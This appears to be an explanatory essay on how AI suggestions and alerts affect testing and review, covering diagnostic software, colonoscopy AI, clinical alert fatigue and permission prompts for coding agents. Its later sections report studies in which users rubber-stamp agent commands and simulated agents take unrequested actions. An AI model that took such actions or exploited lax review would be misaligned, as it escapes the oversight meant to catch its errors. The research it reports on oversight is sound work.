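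A second test can correct many of these mistakes. Suppose all 585 people with a positive result in the last row take another test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently. It is positive for 81 of the 90 who have the condition and about 25 of the 495 who don't, so about 77% of the people with two positive results have the condition. But 495 people needed the second test only because the first was wrong, and about 25 of them still test positive and may go on to an invasive procedure. The two tests also miss 19 of the 100 people who have the condition.

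These costs change the rule for when an option is worth checking. The earlier rule, p × B > c, assumed that checking always gives the right answer. If F is the average cost of following up a false positive, a fallible test is worth ordering only if

p × sensitivity × B > c + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × F.

In the invented list of ten, the seventh entry had a probability of .02, with B at 100 and c at 1, so testing for it had a benefit of .02 × 100 = 2, twice the cost. With the test in the table and an F of 20, the benefit falls to .02 × .9 × 100 = 1.8 and the cost rises to 1 + .98 × .05 × 20 = 1.98, so the entry is no longer worth testing for.

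The 40% figure is based on a separate test for every diagnosis. Doctors rule out some diagnoses with a question and cover several others with a single scan, so a list of ten diagnoses rarely leads to ten tests. Finding the actual number requires studies of doctors at work.

### Testing with older diagnosis software

Programs that list possible diagnoses are much older than chatbots. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006) studied Isabel, a program that matches a patient's symptoms to descriptions of diseases. Junior doctors in four British children's units used it when they were unsure of a diagnosis. They first entered their own diagnoses, tests and treatments, then saw ten suggestions and could revise their plans.

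The average number of diagnoses they considered rose from 2.2 to 3.2, while the average number of tests rose only from 2.7 to 2.9, or about one extra test for every five extra diagnoses. If those tests had 95% specificity, they would add about one false positive per 100 patients, a small drawback given that many of the extra diagnoses were useful. A panel of senior doctors had named the diagnoses that a safe assessment of each child must include, and the share of assessments that left out at least one of these fell from 45.2% to 32.7%.

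The doctors also did much of the filtering themselves, adding on average only one diagnosis after seeing ten. But the study had no control group, and it counted tests at a single moment, so it missed any that followed from the first results. One of the researchers worked for the charity behind Isabel, and two others later held shares in the company that sells it.

Other studies of such programs found mixed effects on testing. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles and found the evidence inconclusive. In another study of Isabel, doctors added at least one important test in 9.3% of cases, while a 1975 study of a different program found fewer unnecessary tests. A randomized trial from 2005 found more laboratory testing and higher overall use of resources, with no significant improvement in the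 quality of care. Its software guided treatment as well as diagnosis, however, so the extra tests may not have come from a list of diagnoses. A later study without random assignment found lower hospital costs.

The best direct evidence is the Swiss trial DDX-BRO, which Marcin and colleagues had planned partly to settle the question of cost. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Four emergency departments switched between periods with and without a newer version of Isabel, in random order. The 1,204 patients had fever, abdominal pain, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, all of which have many possible causes. With Isabel, doctors entered each patient's symptoms after the physical examination and received a list of diagnoses before deciding on further tests.

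The software made no measurable difference to diagnosis. In both groups, 18% of patients had at least one sign of a possible diagnostic problem within two weeks, such as a changed diagnosis or an unplanned visit to a doctor. Testing in the emergency department didn't differ significantly either. With the software, 40% of patients had a CT scan, compared with 38% without it, and 46% had an ultrasound, compared with 48%. The largest gap, in sputum tests (25% with the software and 19% without), could be due to chance. The median cost of the emergency visit was 884 Swiss francs with the software and 908 without. After statistical adjustment, the difference was zero, with an uncertainty range of about 7% either way.

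The trial is good evidence that a list of diagnoses need not cause a surge in testing, but weaker evidence that it causes no extra tests at all. The published figures show only whether a patient had each type of test, not how many. About 95% of patients in both groups had blood tests, so if doctors ordered more blood tests per patient, the increase would show up only in the costs. The researchers also left tests after discharge for a separate report, although follow-up tests for a doubtful result often happen only after the patient has gone home.

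One result may reflect such later effects. Within seven days, 10% of patients in the software group had sought unscheduled medical care, compared with 7% of the others, a statistically significant difference. By 14 days the figures were 12% and 11%, and the difference was no longer significant. The seven-day result could be a false positive. Hautz and colleagues tested 15 secondary outcomes, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 54%. Some of these outcomes overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but a single significant result among 15 is not strong evidence of harm.

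One possible reason testing didn't increase is that a senior doctor discussed every case with the resident and may have talked them out of unlikely diagnoses. Another is that the software had little influence on what the residents thought. At discharge, about a fifth of patients in each group had any diagnosis on record besides the main one, though tests could have ruled out others by then. A language model that explains its suggestions might persuade doctors more often. The trial compared having a list with not having one, so it can't show whether ten diagnoses lead to more tests than three.

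### Scans chosen by doctors and by language models

*Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) compared the scans that doctors had ordered with those that two language models recommended for 117 emergency cases from a Boston hospital's records. Each model read the patient's history and vital signs, then chose the most relevant topic from the American College of Radiology's guidelines. A separate program looked up the scans that the guidelines recommend for that topic. Radiologists and medical students then agreed on which scans were appropriate for each patient.

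| | Scans per case | Average share of scans that were appropriate | Patients given a scan when they needed none | Patients given no scan when they needed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.41 | 39.3% | 7.76% | 6.03% |
| Claude Sonnet-3.5 | 1.83 | 58.0% | 6.90% | 3.45% |
| Llama 3 | 1.54 | 61.5% | 6.90% | 6.03% |

Claude Sonnet-3.5 recommended 30% more scans than the doctors ordered, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Llama 3 recommended 9% more, which could be due to chance. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

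The models recommended more scans than the doctors did, and a larger share of those scans were appropriate, although the difference in that share was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet-3.5. Neither model differed significantly from the doctors in how often it recommended a scan for a patient who needed none. That measure leaves out extra scans for patients who did need one, so recommending three scans for a patient who needs only one doesn't affect it.

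The models' totals may also be too high. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, the guidelines accept either of two scans. A doctor would normally order one, but the lookup program returns both. The doctors' orders came from complete hospital records, so some may reflect information the models weren't given.

The models differed from the doctors more in which scans they chose than in how many. On a measure of overlap from 0% to 100%, the two models' recommendations scored 65.5% with each other but only about 10% with the doctors' orders. A hospital that followed the models would change which scans its patients had, even if the total stayed the same.

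An AI's recommendation leads to a scan only if someone accepts it. Yao and colleagues also asked 23 medical students and seven resident physicians to choose scans for 50 simulated patients, and gave them AI recommendations for a random half of the patients. The recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 15.8% to 25.0% without significantly increasing unnecessary scans. But each participant could order at most one scan per patient, so the experiment can't show whether people with AI advice would order more scans.

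### AI polyp detection in colonoscopy

The effects of AI prompts are much better documented in colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, or growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over many years, and others are harmless. AI detection software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. The boxes appear one after another rather than all at once, and researchers have measured most of their effects.

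*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of more than 30,000 patients. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. The share of adenomas they missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1%. Detection of advanced growths, which are the most likely to become dangerous, rose much less, from 11.5% to 12.7% of patients. For every 1,000 patients, AI helped doctors find adenomas in 80 more people but advanced growths in only 12 more.

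Doctors using AI also removed more harmless polyps. Saridakis and colleagues put the increase at 11% to 39%, and Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas (2026), in *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, cite the higher figure. Each removal carries a small risk and sends another sample to the laboratory. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* cites pooled trials in which the share of patients advised to have more intensive follow-up also rose, from 8.4% to 11.3%, or 29 more people per 1,000.

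Most of this extra work comes from correct detections, not false positives. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, counted boxes that stayed on the screen for more than three seconds without marking a polyp. The median was two per examination, mostly caused by folds in the bowel wall, and the doctor could dismiss them by looking. A tiny adenoma, by contrast, is a real finding. Removing it helps the patient only if it would have become dangerous, but finding it may mean years of further colonoscopies either way. A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, since it would find even more of these small growths.

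Some trials have found little or no benefit. In Maas and colleagues' trial of 497 patients at seven hospitals, doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients when using AI and 37.7% without it. The doctors were experienced and did far better without AI than the researchers had expected, which left less room for improvement. The uncertainty range runs from about 8 points worse with AI to 9 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out the eight-point gain from the pooled analysis. Doctors using AI also found more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss and can become cancerous, but this result was only just statistically significant.

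*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two larger trials of people whose stool test had shown signs of blood. AI did not increase the number of advanced growths found in either trial. In one, with over 1,000 patients, doctors using AI found more adenomas but did not remove more harmless polyps. Extra removals are therefore not inevitable, and may depend on how well doctors judge what the software marks.

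No randomized trial has yet shown that AI detection leads to fewer cancers or deaths, according to Saridakis and colleagues. Estimates of its long-term effects come from simulations, whose results differ. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes an American model in which AI prevents 7,194 cancers and 2,089 deaths a year and saves $290 million. The model assumes that the gains in detection persist from one screening to the next and prevent cancer. A European model found only small and uncertain reductions in cancer over ten years.

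Guidelines have reached different conclusions. In the World Endoscopy Organization's 2023 statement, *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 80% of the experts agreed that AI detection would probably raise costs in the short term, and the same share agreed that savings on cancer treatment could eventually offset the increase. In 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favor of using AI, as Puig and Pellisé report. Other guidance, cited by Saridakis and colleagues, recommends neither for nor against routine use because the evidence on important outcomes is so uncertain. The extra polyp removals and follow-up appointments happen now, while any prevented cancers are years away, so a panel's recommendation depends on how much weight it gives to a benefit that nobody has yet observed.

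Colonoscopy is an imperfect parallel for a list of diagnoses, because a doctor can inspect a marked spot within seconds, whereas a suggested diagnosis may need a blood test or a scan. But the colonoscopy example shows that AI can improve detection and increase unnecessary treatment at the same time, and that a study that measures only detection will miss the unnecessary treatment.

### Systems that also advise against tests

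AI can also reduce testing. Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator (2025), an AI system designed to account for the cost of tests, reached better accuracy at lower cost in simulated cases. Simulated patients don't return with complications or have a year of repeat scans, so the savings might differ in a hospital. The result still shows that better diagnosis doesn't necessarily require more tests.

Guidelines can have a similar effect. When Yao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet-3.5 to choose scans directly, it often recommended unnecessary scans and sometimes omitted necessary ones. Making it choose a guideline topic first reduced both kinds of error in all five sets of test cases. If the model had just become more reluctant to recommend scans, it would have missed more of the necessary ones.

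Hautz and colleagues cite ELMO, a Belgian trial with real patients, in which 280 family doctors treated 10,663 people. Its software suggested suitable laboratory tests but did not list diagnoses. The doctors' test orders became more appropriate, and diagnostic errors did not increase.

Whether AI leads to more or fewer tests therefore depends mainly on whether it also identifies which possibilities are not worth testing for. If it only lists ten diagnoses, the doctor has to justify every test not ordered. If the list stays in the patient's record, skipping a test for lung cancer may feel riskier than ordering one, even when the chance of cancer is tiny. A system that shows the same ten diagnoses but recommends tests for only three gives the doctor a reason to skip the other seven. In the earlier example, this would cut the chance of a false positive from 37% to about 10% for a patient whose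 illness is among the three.

Such advice can't rest on probability alone, because a rule that cut off the bottom of the list would treat equally unlikely diagnoses alike. Suppose two diagnoses each have a 1% chance of being right, and testing for either costs about 2, as before. If one is a minor illness and finding it is worth 100, the expected benefit of the test is 0.9, so the doctor shouldn't test for it. If the other is a torn aorta and finding it is worth 1,000, the expected benefit is 9 and the test is well worth doing.

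Advice against testing can also be wrong, and the mistake is as hard to notice as a diagnosis that a filter has removed, because there is no result to show that the skipped test would have found something. An unneeded scan is easier to notice because it leaves a bill and a report.

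## Alerts and approval requests that people stop reading

People facing a long queue may dismiss an alert or approve a request without reading it, because of what the earlier ones were like. Suppose a programmer is working with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software and asks permission before each command. The first twenty requests are to list files, run tests or search for text, and the programmer reads and approves them all. By the twenty-first, the programmer expects to approve and may click before reading the whole command.

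Most items in such queues need no action. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites reports that 83% of the alerts reaching security teams are false positives, and that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid. Dismissing an alert is therefore usually right, and it saves the effort of reading carefully. Each dismissal that does no visible damage makes the next one easier.

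A run of harmless items is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 200 harmless requests in a row, up to about 1.5% of requests could still be dangerous, by the same calculation as for a filter's discarded options. At 100 requests a day, that could mean one or two dangerous ones daily. Some harm may also go unnoticed, for example if a command copied a password to another computer.

The rare dangerous item can also look like all the others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in the script. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine's security display that lists a hostile connection alongside a notice about outdated printer software. They argue that a sailor who has seen mostly false alerts is rational to ignore the display, until a real intrusion arrives.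 They wrote a position paper and have not yet tested how sailors behave.

### Telling fatigue from good judgment

Skipping alerts can be sensible. If one alert in 1,000 matters and each takes 10 seconds to read, a person must read for almost three hours to find the one that matters. That is worth doing for a fatal drug interaction but not for a reminder about a missing form. With alert fatigue, a tired or overloaded person also skips the alerts that deserve a response.

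The usual measure in hospitals is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, gives a range of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) puts the upper end above 90%. The 49% to 96% range dates back to at least 2006, when it appeared in a review that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

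A high override rate may only mean that the alerts are bad. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to verify a patient's home medications even when the pharmacists haven't yet done their part. Alerts can also appear at the wrong time. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* dismissed prompts to update a patient's resuscitation status because they appeared when the doctor had opened the chart for something else. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns against equating overrides with fatigue or inattention.

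Two pharmacists can have the same override rate even if only one of them reads the alerts. Suppose each receives 1,000 alerts, of which 100 need action, and overrides 900, a rate of 90%. The first reads the alerts and acts on 90 important ones and 10 others, missing 10 that needed action. The second clicks through almost at random and acts on 10 important alerts and 90 unimportant ones, missing 90 that needed action.

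Telling fatigue from good judgment requires someone to assess, independently of the pharmacist, whether each alert deserved a response. If people handle equally important alerts worse late in a shift than early, fatigue is the better explanation. Response times also help, since nobody can read a paragraph in half a second. An organization can also plant test items with a known right answer.

Even without such data, the pattern of overrides can be informative. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and the rate did not change significantly between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, while the paper's counts imply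 a rate of only 4% for everyone else. The override rate was also lower for patients with the more serious form of the problem (30%, compared with 39%).

This looks more like judgment than fatigue, because a doctor may reasonably be less worried about a drug the patient has already tolerated. It could also be habit, if the doctor had dismissed the same warning for that patient before. The counts don't show whether each override was right.

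### How acceptance falls as reminders multiply

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue using records from 2010 to 2013, when alerts followed fixed rules. One was overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use. The records covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

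Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no apparent difference. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1% overall, so it could not fall much further.

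If the 30% fall applied to an individual doctor, extra reminders could eventually reduce how many the doctor acts on. The table uses an assumed 30% acceptance rate for a doctor who gets one reminder.

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.36 |
| 6 | 5% | 0.30 |

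On these assumptions, six reminders lead to no more action than one. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders. Clinicians with more reminders may also have had sicker patients with more urgent problems, although the analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation. Nobody checked whether the overrides were appropriate.

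Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. Among six newly introduced reminders, acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, which was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. But six is a small number, and they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

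Pharmacists' override rate at one hospital reportedly fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Removing alerts that pharmacists always override could produce this drop even if they read the remaining alerts no more carefully. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93. They then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. To show that attention had improved, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

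### Warnings graded by severity at Penda Health

Newer technology has not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff in some hospitals turned alarms off.

An AI system can try to keep people reading its alerts by interrupting them only for serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies one such system, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult uses a language model to review the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It then shows one of three colors. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open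 or ignore. Red means a safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing.

Setting the threshold for red took several attempts. In early tests, missing details of the patient's history triggered too many red warnings. Acknowledging one red warning could also set off another before the clinician had finished typing. The first version had no green signal, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

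The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with about half of the clinicians in each clinic randomly assigned to use AI Consult. Independent physicians then rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

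At first, seeing the serious (red) warnings made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved. It also ran the tool invisibly for the control group, to see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The share started at 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked among their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% afterwards.

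These figures suggest that training and management, as well as the number of warnings, affect whether people act on them. But clinicians who know a manager is counting red warnings have a reason to make them disappear, and some may have changed what they wrote without changing the patient's care. The measure also can't distinguish a clinician who never read the warning from one who read it and disagreed.

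The colors did carry information, as the error rates by final color show.

| Type of error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Raters found treatment errors in a third of visits even when the signal was green, and the color was not a useful guide to the choice of tests. A clinician who reads only the red warnings will save effort but still miss many errors. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the percentages are rough. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

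*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested the tool again at Penda, without extra incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit.

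It also includes independent judgments, which override rates lack. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified. Bad warnings therefore can't explain most of the poor responses.

Unread warnings can't explain most of the unjustified decisions either. Even if all 232 complete refusals were unjustified, that leaves 484 unjustified decisions by clinicians who followed at least part of the advice, so they must have read some of it. They may have lacked time, disagreed with a particular step or found it impractical for that patient.

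### Permission prompts from coding agents

Coding agents also generate long queues of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe. But many users have stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had rules that let practically any command run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of problems, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given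 enough information to judge the action. A prompt normally shows the command but not which files it will change.

A research vendor hired by Anthropic gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

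Because the right answer was known, this is better evidence of poor scrutiny than the 97% approval rate. There are still good reasons for caution. Anthropic published the results to promote an automated replacement for the prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

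The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers. If Anthropic randomized how many prompts came before it, the result is an experiment on queue length, but Anthropic doesn't say that it did. Otherwise, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, or may have had different tasks.

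Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may have brought a habit of approving from their daily work, problems that shorter sessions would not fix.

### Growing trust in AI-written code

Similar changes occur over months when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

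Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish habit from justified trust. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI's changes stayed about the same size. Approval of them rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the date, although the two are hard to separate for someone who reviews code every week.

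The researchers conclude that habit is the better explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the AI would have inspected its code just as closely. That doesn't follow, because someone with good reason to trust a source can sensibly check it less, and better code gets fewer comments even from a careful reviewer. The study didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. Counting the faults later found in approved code would help settle the question.

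### What programmers say they check

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

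Many respondents described a sensible way to choose which requests to check closely. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If people did this reliably, a high approval rate would do little harm. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was supposed to be clearly dangerous, so people may be worse at spotting the requests that need scrutiny than they believe. The two studies involved different people, and only Anthropic's measured what people did.

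Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of less careful reviewers. The difference could be due to chance. This is a gap in oversight because some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, leave no trace in the finished code.

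Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who weren't (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions. Half of all respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

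### Rare errors and the price of vigilance

People also have less reason to stay alert as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes a theoretical result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that an organization must pay people more to keep looking for an AI system's errors as those errors become rarer.

In a simplified example, an employer pays a reviewer for each AI output that turns out to be right, and checking an output takes effort that the reviewer values at 10 cents. If the AI is wrong one time in 20, a reviewer who skips the check loses the payment 5% of the time, so the payment must be at least $2 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in 1,000, the payment must be at least $100, and the employer has to pay it for almost every output. The payment rises even though checking takes the same effort, because the employer can't tell a reviewer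 who checked from one who was lucky.

The example assumes that reviewers care only about money, but a doctor also cares about the patient. Planting known errors would lower the payment needed. If one output in 50 contained a planted error, a $5 bonus for each one caught would be enough, which averages about 10 cents per output.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people ease off when the AI seems reliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They favor automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving people only the uncertain ones. This shortens the queue and raises the share of items that need a person's judgment, but nobody then examines the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

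### Approving a plan instead of each command

Combining several items into one alert or request also shortens the queue. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted one alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Similarly, a coding agent can ask for approval of a plan instead of each command.

For example, a website's owner might ask an agent to move the site to a new server. The plan has four steps: copy the files, copy the database, redirect visitors and delete the old site. The owner can easily see that the last step is risky and ask the agent to keep the old site for a month. If the agent instead asked the owner to approve 60 separate commands, the deletion would be one line near the end, after the owner had already approved dozens of others.

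But the plan doesn't show which folder the agent will delete. If the command contains the wrong folder name, the owner can catch the mistake only by reading the command. An owner who approves only the plan also doesn't see which files the agent reads or whether it departs from the plan. Longer plans take longer to check properly, so fewer requests don't necessarily mean less work.

Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of commands, which suggests that they think harder about plans. The gap could instead arise because plans contain more to object to. A user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or because the agent misunderstood the request, and those questions may already be settled by the time the agent proposes a command.

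One compromise is for the user to approve the plan and the agent to ask again if it departs from that plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted this kind of check, compared with 34% of the others. Across all respondents, 65% wanted the agent to ask before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues say that users should also be able to reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise the website's owner might have to approve the deletion to get the other three steps.

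Users can also set rules in advance, but these may protect them less than expected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

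The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked.

In Yan's study, fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The conditions differed in several ways, so the number of prompts may not have caused the difference. Eighteen prompts are also probably too few to tire anyone, and a programmer who faces hundreds a day might still benefit from having fewer.

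## The work of checking what AI generates

AI can generate items much faster than anyone can carefully check them. Early on November 5, 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, received an automated email from Anthropic listing 45 possible security vulnerabilities (Daniel Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The project had signed up to receive the email. A year earlier, in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg had put the usual rate at three or four reports a week, so the email contained about as many as the team used to get in three months. Assessing one report could take from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members.

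### Work saved and work added

The net benefit of using AI for a task is the work it saves in producing something minus the work it adds in checking it. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a change to a program and 15 minutes to check an AI's version of it. Asking for the AI's version takes almost no effort, but if it turns out to be unusable, the programmer has to write the change by hand after all. If u is the share of AI versions that are usable, the average net benefit per change, in minutes, is

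u × 60 − 15.

| Share of versions that are usable | Writing time saved | Checking time added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 15 | 33 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 25% | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | 15 | −9 |

The break-even share is the checking time divided by the writing time, which is 25% here. For a programmer who could write the change in 30 minutes, the share is 50%. If checking takes as long as writing, even a perfect AI saves no time, because the programmer doesn't know it is perfect and still has to check its work.

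The formula assumes that the programmer recognizes every unusable version. But programmers miss some faults, and the time spent repairing them later further reduces the net benefit. The formula also counts only work, so AI may still be worth using if it takes longer but leads to a better result.

Asking an AI for several versions can save more or less time than asking for one, depending on how many the programmer has to read. Suppose half of all versions are usable. A single version then saves 15 minutes on average. With three independent versions, a programmer who reads them in turn and stops at the first usable one saves about 26 minutes on average, while one who has to read all three before choosing saves only 7.5 minutes.

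### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers often can't stop at the first usable version of AI-generated code, because the alternatives arrive mixed together. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) describes engineers who asked AI for code to validate data and got long answers with alternative implementations, optional settings and extra helper functions. The engineers had to work out which of several plausible versions suited the system's design, naming conventions and performance requirements.

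That example comes from Garousi's own field study. The rest of the article rests on eight sources, seven of them blogs and other informal writing by practitioners, and only two of the eight discuss overload. The article is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Garousi advises asking for small pieces that are easy to check, such as a single test for a payment function, instead of the complete software for an online shop.

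Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured the total time developers spent on tasks, including asking AI for code, checking it and repairing it. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to make them 24% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. That rate would save time if writing code took four times as long as checking it, as in the table, but not if writing took only twice as long, which is more likely for developers who know the code well.

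The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code, so checking accounts for only part of the delay. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers.

AI tools have since improved a great deal. METR, the research organization that ran the trial, tried to repeat it with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. But many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the real gain may have been larger.

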